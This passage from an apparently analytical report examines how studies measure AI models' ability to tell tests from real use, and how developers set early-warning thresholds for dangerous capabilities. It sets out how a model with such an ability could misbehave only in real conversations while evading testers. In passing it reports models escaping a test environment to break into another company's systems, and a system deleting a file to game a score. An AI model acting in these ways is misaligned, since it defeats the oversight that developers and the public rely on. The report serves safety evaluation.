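Leaving out Qwen probably strengthened the trend more than any of these choices. The paper says it excluded the family because its results were anomalous and because of earlier reports that test questions had contaminated its training data. An appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not increase with model size. Dropping a family partly because its results don't fit makes the remaining trend look more general than it is.

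### More sizes within a family

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether the 400 SAD prompts came from evaluation or deployment. In the table, a depth near 0 means the probe worked best in the first layers, and a depth near 1 means it worked best in the last.

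| Model | Probe AUROC, best layer | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
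| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

An AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024 with this many prompts. Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, but the difference between its two largest models could be. Gemma 2's AUROC declines throughout.

Comparing only two sizes per family can easily mislead. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen sizes, the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the lower in eight. Someone who had only the 0.5B and 14B models would have reported growth, but with only the 3B and 32B models they would have reported decline.

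The probe's AUROC also poorly predicts how well the models answer. The two Qwen models with the highest AUROCs did slightly worse than chance when asked, though in Gemma 2 both scores fall together. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC in the table, but its answers were at chance, and only 60% of them were in a usable format. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly and so make it available in earlier layers, but warns that a probe can't establish this.

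Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the SAD prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, Qwen models reproduced the rest about as poorly as the other families did. All 11 models predicted these prompts less well than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them easier to predict. The models' training data may still have included a good deal of text about AI evaluations in general.

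These results count against a universal power law, but Manek did not strictly replicate the earlier study. The claimed trend comes from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, none of which Manek tested, and Manek's largest model has 32 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the earlier study. The scores also differ. Manek reports the highest AUROC itself, with deployment as the positive class, so a layer that ranked prompts strongly backwards would raise the earlier paper's score but not Manek's. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both papers, and its signal doesn't grow steadily with size in either.

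### Training and format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on direct questions in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts, counting a network twice if they ran it both with and without a reasoning mode. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

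AUROC rose slightly with model size, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. *Instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, that is equivalent to making the model between 5 and 270 times larger. A plot that combined untuned small models with tuned large ones would greatly exaggerate the effect of size. Switching the reasoning mode on changed AUROC by less than 0.015.

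The models relied heavily on format to recognise tests. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and formal, while real requests are often casual. Nayan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 5,733 prompts in which both styles occur in both settings. Several of the better detectors fell to about chance. The best score was 0.622, from a version of Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters. A small Phi-4 model scored 0.329, well below the chance level of 0.5. If the models were scored by absolute distance from 0.5, the Phi-4 model would rank above the Gemma model, with 0.171 against 0.122.

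Nayan and colleagues also used probes, and their results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B show how far apart the scores for one model can be.

| Measurement of Gemma 2 9B | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked about chat transcripts | AUROC 0.676 |
| Asked, with format controlled | AUROC 0.508 |
| Asked about SAD prompts | 57.5% correct |
| Asked about SAD prompts, each with a preface stating that the AI is being tested | 33.8% correct |
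| Difference-of-averages probe on SAD, best layer | AUROC 0.707 |
| The same probe, averaged over all layers | AUROC 0.480 |
| The same type of probe with format controlled, best layer | AUROC 0.718 |
| Probe fitted to other SAD prompts | AUROC 0.996 |

The drop to 33.8% may not show a failure to recognise tests, because calling every prompt a test is correct if the preface is taken as true. Nayan and colleagues interpret it as a collapse in behaviour while the internal signal remains, since the fitted probe stayed at 0.991 on the prefaced prompts. But a probe fitted to SAD can learn any difference between its benchmark questions and its user requests, including topic and style, so a near-perfect AUROC doesn't show that the network represents the idea of being tested. The format-controlled 0.718 is better evidence that it does, though that figure still comes from the best layer.

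Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across the whole set of models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at spotting tests in transcripts changed their compliance with harmful requests less when the researchers reframed those requests as, for example, hypothetical or about to be graded ($\rho = -0.79$). Detection in transcripts had almost no relation to detection with format controlled ($\rho = -0.18$) or to the probe's AUROC ($\rho = -0.11$). With 32 to 36 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.35 would not reach significance, so these scores may be loosely related, but a developer who tracked one of them would learn little about the others.

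### What models mention unprompted

Spontaneous mentions agree with probes no better than direct answers do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared spontaneous mentions with probes in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Every model had a layer at which the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7. Each model then answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times each, and an automatic grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the grader's was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six, a random direction correlated with the grader's score at least as strongly as the probe did.

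The probe's direction has some influence on what models write. When Heidari and colleagues added it to the activity of four of the models as they generated text, the grader's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to 1.5 points. Nayan and colleagues found that a similar intervention barely changed a model's judgements when applied at one layer, but changed them substantially when applied at three layers at once. Random directions had much less effect. So the probes find something that can affect behaviour, even though its natural variation is of little use for predicting when a model will mention a test.

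The tester's choice of cut-off can determine whether awareness of being tested appears to rise or fall during training. Heidari and colleagues graded answers from OLMo 3 32B at several stages of its training, giving 1 for weak or ambiguous signs of awareness, 2 for explicit awareness and 3 for adapting strategically to the test. The share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning model, but the share scoring 2 or 3 fell from 0.53% to 0.13%, or from 16 answers to 4 out of 3,000. These counts are small, and only the final model reasoned before answering, so neither trend is well established.

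Size had no consistent effect either. The share of answers with any sign of awareness was about twice as high in the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model as in the smaller one, and nearly the same in Qwen3 8B and 32B. The largest model of the six, Nemotron 49B, had the lowest share, 0.17%.

### Questions and transcripts

EvalDetectBench, which produced the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for twelve models, uses direct questions because companies rarely give outsiders access to the internal activity of their most capable models. Li and colleagues tested closed models from three companies, and each company's newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's models also improved, but two of the three came out in the same month. The oldest, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the company's line of small models, so Anthropic's curve mixes the effects of release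 date and size.

How often a model labels a transcript an evaluation can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from a set of professional tasks and a set of programming tasks. It almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked about its origin. One of these tasks, building a financial spreadsheet, included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 judged that real work also gets reviewed.

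Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions that worked best for each model, up to five from a list of 20. This raised AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some models and not at all for others, compared with a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1. The order of models on a capability curve can therefore depend on which model the questions were chosen for.

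The transcripts of ordinary use introduce a subtler bias, because an AI system wrote half of each conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge conversations produced by each of the six. All six rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in judgements, although it has no bearing on whether the conversation was a test. Replacing the last few messages with the judging model's own did not remove the effect.

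Li and colleagues correct for this bias by shifting the scores slightly towards what each model gives to transcripts from its own family. The correction raised AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the model. OpenAI's newest model scored only 0.05 higher than its oldest, so it is hard to be confident in differences of that size. The AUROCs for the twelve models do not include the correction.

### What AUROC leaves out

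A model that behaved differently in tests would have to commit itself at some point to treating a conversation as a test or as real. The harm depends on how often it would be wrong at that point, which AUROC does not measure. If $u$ is the share of real conversations that a detector mistakes for tests at some cut-off, and $\text{TPR}(u)$ is the share of tests it catches at the same cut-off, then

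$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

AUROC is thus an average over every possible cut-off, including many that no model would have reason to use.

Two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.75, show the difference. The first recognises half of all real conversations with certainty and can't tell the other half from tests. The second recognises half of all tests with certainty and can't tell the other half from real conversations. A model with the first detector could behave badly in half of its real conversations without ever doing so in a test. A model with the second that behaved badly in some share of real conversations would also behave badly in at least half that share of tests, so testers would have a good chance of catching it.

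AUROC can also understate how fast the dangerous part of the ability is growing. Suppose that scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, and that a model sets its cut-off so that it mistakes only 1% of tests for real use. It would then correctly identify 9% of real conversations at an AUROC of 0.76, 28% at 0.89 and 50% at 0.95. The AUROC rises by a quarter over that range, while the share of real conversations in which the model could safely misbehave grows more than fivefold.

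Measurements of Llama 3.1 8B show that a model's ranking ability, measured by AUROC, does not determine its error rates. In one of Nayan and colleagues' experiments, the model had an AUROC of 0.676. It classified 79% of tests as evaluations, but also 67% of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, a classification of "evaluation" would raise the probability of a test from 0.10% to only 0.12%. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity in two different ways. The AUROC fell to almost the same value in both cases, 0.601 and 0.608, but the model classified 46% of real conversations as evaluations in the first case and 79% in the second.

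Li and colleagues still had a good reason to prefer AUROC. If a direct question makes a model more inclined to answer "evaluation" by the same amount for every transcript, neither the ranking nor the AUROC changes. They concede that the inclination may be stronger for ambiguous transcripts, which would change the ranking. The property that makes AUROC robust for comparing models also prevents it from detecting a general shift towards suspicion or trust, which could change how a model behaves.

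Testers can pick a cut-off themselves. Nguyen and colleagues chose the one that maximised the share of tests caught plus the share of real prompts correctly passed. Across four sets of prompts designed to study deception, their probe then classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. This cut-off is useful for finding unrealistic tests, but it gives equal weight to missing a test and mistaking a real prompt for one. A deceptive model might weigh these errors very differently, and nobody has measured the cut-off it would use.

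### Whether the ability is growing

The best evidence that test recognition is growing is that newer closed models recognise tests better than older ones in all three companies' lines. This is suggestive, but each line has only two or three models, and the newest came out in March 2026. Among open models, size has a small positive effect when researchers ask models directly whether they are being tested and don't control for format. Probes show no consistent effect of size in families with enough models to reveal a bend in the curve, and most open models mention being tested too rarely, when not asked, to show a trend.

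None of this supports a forecast from model size. Extending the rate of 0.07 per tenfold increase in size from Qwen3 14B would put human-level detection at around 440 billion parameters. But instruction tuning alone can add more than the remaining 0.105, so a change in training could bring a much smaller model to that level. The forecast would also be about transcripts whose format gives away much of the answer. If a developer's real traffic looked more like its tests, a model at the same point on the curve could be no better than guessing at telling them apart.

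## Choosing a score and setting the alarm

A developer who wanted an alarm for evaluation awareness would have to choose among conflicting scores, and one of them, AUROC, doesn't measure the error rates the harm depends on. Other precursors have the same problem. The form of the harm determines which score a developer can use to express the danger level, and that score often makes a poor alarm.

### Four forms of harm

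*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the danger level to a gate, beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's money, skills and equipment form a ladder towards the gate, and the model adds rungs. The same model can bring a well-equipped laboratory to the gate while leaving a beginner far below it. A danger level therefore has to specify an actor, and often how many attempts that actor can make.

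| Form of harm | Score that states the danger level | Score that warns of it | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step must succeed | Completion rate for the whole task | Per-step reliability, with a separate curve for any hard step | Completion stays near zero while the steps improve |
| One success in many attempts is enough | Chance of at least one success in the attempts the actor can afford | Success rate of a single attempt, on a logarithmic scale | The dangerous single-attempt rate may be too low for a small test to detect |
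| Rare event at large scale | Expected number of harmful answers across all queries after release | Highest elicitation probabilities in the test, extended to the size of the deployment | The deployment is far larger than any test |
| Steady level of quality | Average quality, as experts rate it | The same score, at a lower level | They need not differ |

In the second case, suppose someone can make 1,000 attempts and the developer sets the danger level at an even chance of at least one success. By the repeated-attempts formula, a model reaches that level with a single-attempt success rate of only 0.07%. A test of 20 attempts would record no successes about 99% of the time.

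The third case involves many different queries instead of repeated tries at one task, and even a large test may contain none of the dangerous queries.

Persuasive writing is an example of the fourth. If better writing sways more readers, harm grows with average quality, and one graded score can serve both purposes, with a different level for each. The tester should still check whether the model has suddenly become very good at a few items, since the average may not show this.

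Which row applies can depend on whether the model acts alone or helps a person. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that scores each task in two ways. The pass/fail score for the whole task suits the threat of a model acting alone, while the average over sub-tasks suits the threat of a model helping a person, because each sub-task the model finishes may be useful to someone who can do the others. When the threat is a model helping a person, the number of sub-tasks completed is itself a measure of danger, and a developer who treated it only as an early sign would act too late.

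### Three alarms for six models

The first row of the table is the hardest to handle with a small test. Take the six hypothetical models whose per-step reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and whose completion rates on a ten-step task rise from 0.1% to 82%. The danger level is 50% completion, which the fifth model is the first to pass. The developer makes 20 attempts with each model and considers three alarms:

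- *Measured completion of 50%*, which means at least 10 successes in 20 attempts.
- *The first success*, which means any completed attempt.
- *Measured per-step reliability of 0.80.* The developer starts the model from a prepared state at every step, so 20 attempts give 200 graded steps.

The table shows the chance, rounded to the nearest percentage point, that each alarm would sound at each model if it had not sounded before.

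| Model | True completion rate | Measured completion of 50% | First success | Measured reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| 3 | 11% | 0% | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 35% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first alarm is set at the danger level, so it gives no warning except by luck. It has a 12% chance of sounding one model early and an 11% chance of not sounding until the sixth model, after the danger has arrived.

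The first success is a much better alarm. It has a 44% chance of sounding at the second model and, if it hasn't sounded by then, a 90% chance at the third, so it has a 94% chance of sounding by the third model, at least two models before the danger level.

If the alarm sounds at the first success, the completion rate at which it is likely to sound depends on how many attempts the developer makes. It has an even chance of sounding at a completion rate of 3.4% with 20 attempts, or 0.7% with 100. A developer who gives each new model more attempts is therefore lowering the alarm level, perhaps without intending to.

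The third model's true reliability is exactly 0.80, the level that sets off the third alarm. If the developer could measure reliability exactly, the alarm would always sound at this model, but with 200 graded steps it does so only slightly more than half the time. If the alarm misses the third model, it sounds at the fourth, which leaves a lead of one model instead of two. Lowering the alarm level to 0.75 raises the chance of sounding at the third model to 97%, but it also introduces a 7% chance of sounding at the second.

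Reliability still shows the developer progress more clearly than the completion rate does. From the second model to the third, the completion rate rises by 8 percentage points, but with 20 attempts its standard error at the third model is 7 points. Reliability rises by 10 points, with a standard error of 3 points.

These results change if the danger level is lower. Gekker and colleagues set it at a 10% success rate in an example about attacks by insiders. At that level, the third of the six models is already dangerous. The first success would then give advance notice only 45% of the time, and the reliability alarm would almost never give any.

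A single hard step in a task can also set off the reliability alarm falsely. In the earlier example of such a task, model A's average of 81% would set off the alarm, although the model almost never completes the task. If later models never pass the hard step more than 1% of the time, they can't complete the task more than 1% of the time, so they never gain the ability.

Testing several models can also make a first success likely, even when each model's completion rate is low. If five successive models each have a 1% completion rate and get 20 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

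Replacing the average with the geometric mean would remove the reliability alarm's mistake, since the geometric mean can't rise above 63% while the hard step stays at 1%. But if the next model passed the hard step 90% of the time and each of the others 99% of the time, completion would jump to 82% without any warning from the geometric mean. The average would have shown beforehand, correctly, that the model could do nearly everything else. A developer can keep that information by plotting the hard step separately, and can treat a high average with one weak step as a reason to work out how a future model might get past that step.

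### How far below the danger level

A lower alarm level gives more time and more false alarms. How low it needs to be depends on how much the test can understate the model, how much models improve between tests, and how much they improve while the developer responds. If improvement is steady on the chosen scale, the alarm level $A$ should satisfy

$$A \le D - e - r(\Delta + R),$$

where $D$ is the danger level, $e$ is the amount by which the test can understate a model's ability, $r$ is the improvement per month, $\Delta$ is the number of months between tests, and $R$ is the number of months the developer needs to respond.

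The formula describes the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alarm level although its true level is higher by $e$. The developer tests again after $\Delta$ months and the alarm sounds. The developer then spends $R$ months building safeguards while models keep improving. A developer that can stop training at once needs a smaller $R$ than one that plans to keep training while it builds safeguards, unless other companies' progress also affects the harm.

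This formula works better with the logarithm of a time horizon than with completion rates, which rise slowly at first and quickly later. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 32 hours, horizons double every four months, the developer tests every four months, and safeguards take eight months to build. The wait for the next test and the time to build safeguards can add up to twelve months. The horizon doubles three times in that period, so the alarm level can be no higher than 4 hours. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, roughly the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the alarm level falls to 2 hours.

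The alarm level is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If horizons double every three months, it falls to 1 hour. With the original doubling time, testing every month would raise the alarm level to 3.4 hours and so reduce false alarms. Another advantage of an alarm level of a few hours is that METR's suite can measure horizons of that length much better than horizons of 32 hours.

Giving the model more attempts reduces only part of the measurement error. A tester who uses poor prompts or software will underestimate what the model can do, however many attempts it gets. Shah and colleagues cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which other researchers raised performance by up to 20 times, through changes that included giving the model tools and letting it reason in writing. An alarm level should allow for some improvement of this kind after the test, though nobody knows how much.

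Improvement may also be sudden. Shah and colleagues argue that the less predictable progress is, the wider the margin has to be, until adequate protection becomes too expensive. They can accept some surprises if these are not too large, frequent or general. They searched the literature on emergence and found that most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. In only a few cases did a model go from chance to over 90%. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, after training compute had grown more than tenfold.

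That record is only moderately reassuring for the ten-step task. If the danger level is 50% completion, a developer who wanted protection against a 50-point jump would have to set the alarm at zero. No margin on the completion scale is wide enough, which is another reason to set the alarm on a precursor that shows progress earlier.

A wide margin also has drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict can lead to unnecessary restrictions, and that people may then ignore it when a real risk appears. Developers can limit these drawbacks by starting with a mild response. An early alarm might trigger only more frequent tests and work on safeguards, with a pause in training reserved for a later alarm.

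### Developers' rules on early warning

Google DeepMind has come closest to endorsing graded scores for this purpose. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement across scales instead of giving a binary pass or fail, and suggested milestones as one way to do this. They also described how developers set a margin, which they call a safety buffer. The developer chooses a distance from the danger level, in months or in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods), then looks for a set of test results that would show that a model is that far away.

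Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, aimed for a new round of tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval is longer than the range of the fine-tuning forecasts, which reached at most 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model they used.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) instead ties a full assessment to a new frontier model's first release outside the company. The company reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and if it believes this could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. For each of its danger levels, called Critical Capability Levels, it defines an "alert threshold", which should flag a model when that level may be reached before the next full assessment.

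This definition covers the time between tests, $\Delta$, but not the time needed to respond, $R$, although Shah and colleagues had said the buffer was meant to give time to prepare safeguards. The definition also allows different types of score, since an alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other sources. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, so DeepMind now tracks a precursor separately.

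DeepMind can test more often or change an alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small. It can also change the threshold after an alarm if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable after a false alarm like the one with the hard step, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a change was justified or just convenient unless DeepMind published the old threshold, the new one and the results.

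Shah and colleagues use Anthropic's 2024 policy as their example of a buffer in effective compute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026, so neither description is a reliable guide to the company's current rules on early warning.

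Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two kinds of evaluation. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a danger level. *Deep dives* are slower checks, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal safety group then weighs all the evidence, so crossing a threshold does not determine the decision by itself. The framework treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what others might achieve.

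A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, only 32% of alarms were correct. If a deep dive followed each alarm, with the same error rates as the first test and independent errors, that share would rise to 81%. But the two checks together would miss 19% of the arriving abilities instead of 10%. OpenAI's framework partly guards against these misses because it also calls for periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests.

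OpenAI's indicative thresholds indicate that a system has reached a dangerous level of capability, whereas DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to give warning before that happens. OpenAI does provide some advance notice through its two danger levels, High and Critical. For AI self-improvement, it treats High as an earlier milestone by which it should have made significant progress on safety and security. It also commits to starting work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

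The framework gives two indicators for Critical self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The lagging indicator could only be confirmed after the dangerous acceleration had been under way for months.

#### The alarm over Astra

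On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the framework's Critical threshold.

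Astra may already have had the ability on 7 August, and OpenAI spent the 25 days between these announcements gathering evidence, so those days were not lead time. The alarm was still useful against misuse by outsiders because it came before release.

The response also took time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Many research jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitored.

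In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. Eleven days after the Astra alarm, the company was still promising to revise the framework. The time needed to respond should therefore include the time a company needs to settle its rules.

OpenAI has since added other requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, gives early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that OpenAI thinks developers should write before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. It also mentions a framework still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. More checkpoints shorten the interval $\Delta$, but a review can be no more sensitive than the scores it relies on.

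According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI later suggested that developers use perplexity, a smooth score, alongside other evaluations to set shared capability thresholds. The company called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Developers can forecast perplexity well, but it depends on the text used to measure it and can miss a rare skill, so the thresholds would have to depend heavily on the other evaluations.

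### Choosing the score after seeing the results

A developer with several scores and no rule for choosing among them can usually find one that supports the decision it already prefers. Suppose an ability is about to arrive and each of five scores has a 90% chance of sounding the alarm. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one score misses the ability, and the developer could report that one. Similarly, if the ability is not about to arrive and each score has a 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance that at least one raises a false alarm, which a critic could report. Scores computed from the same answers share many of their errors, so the real figures would be lower than 41%, but still higher than the 10% for a single score.

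Shah and colleagues see this risk in the argument that smooth scores make emergence disappear. Researchers may find the right smooth score only after the pass/fail score has jumped. Even if a score would have predicted the last jump, researchers might not have chosen it beforehand, and it may not predict the next one.

#### Fixing the score and the alarm in advance

The most direct remedy is to write down the score and the alarm level before testing the model. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should settle capability thresholds during the design of an evaluation, because disputes then do much less damage than disputes over a finished result. They say a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and allow experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it.

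A useful plan should specify the score, the number of attempts, the token limit, the rule for cheating runs, and the action that follows an alarm. The number of attempts changes what a first success means, and the token limit affects what a model can finish. Changing the rule for cheating runs moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to over 270.

A plan made in advance may be wrong. Howe had planned to compare his signals by rank correlation, but that measure hid the fact that one of them gave almost no warning. A fixed test can also become too easy, or stop being informative once developers train models to do well on it. Developers need to be able to replace a bad score, but they should do so before seeing the next model's results, and score at least one model with both the old and new methods so that readers can connect the two curves.

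A developer who has promised to pause at a certain score may have to pause for an alarm that everyone involved believes is false. Keeping the right to override the alarm weakens the promise. A compromise is to allow overrides only with a published reason, and to record later whether each one was right.

#### Publishing results for each item

If a developer publishes a model's result on every item and attempt, others can compute different scores, look for groups of items that change together, and check whether an average hides a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore the answers of PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because they lacked such results.

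Publishing the items themselves can ruin the test. Gekker and colleagues describe a security exercise that a model had evidently seen in training, since it wrote out the correct contents of a file without opening it. Future models may learn published items in the same way, and the capability curve would then rise without any gain in ability. When the items test dangerous precursors, publishing them or the model's answers could also help someone cause harm.

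Developers can avoid most of this by publishing a table of scores with neutral labels and keeping the text of the test items private. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the shape of the curve, but not whether the items measure what the developer claims. The developer would have to show the full test to auditors it trusts for them to check that. CSIS similarly recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit, but no instructions that would enable misuse.

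#### Reporting a pass/fail score and a graded score together

AISI reported both kinds of score for The Last Ones. The completions showed what the models could already do, and the average number of steps completed provided a warning before any model had finished.

A graded score takes more work because somebody has to define the milestones, prepare the starting states and decide how much credit each part deserves. Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging test that scored an AI system on how closely its output matched a file. The system deleted the file and produced an empty output, which earned it a nearly perfect score.

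A developer who uses two scores also needs a rule for when they disagree. If either score can trigger the same response, and each has a 10% false-alarm rate with independent errors, the combined rate is 19%. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but on the ten-step task the developer would have to wait for the slower score. It makes more sense for each score to trigger a different response. A rise in the graded score could start work on safeguards and more frequent testing, and the first complete success could stop release until those safeguards are ready. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, waiting for one would be too late, so the graded score would have to trigger both responses.
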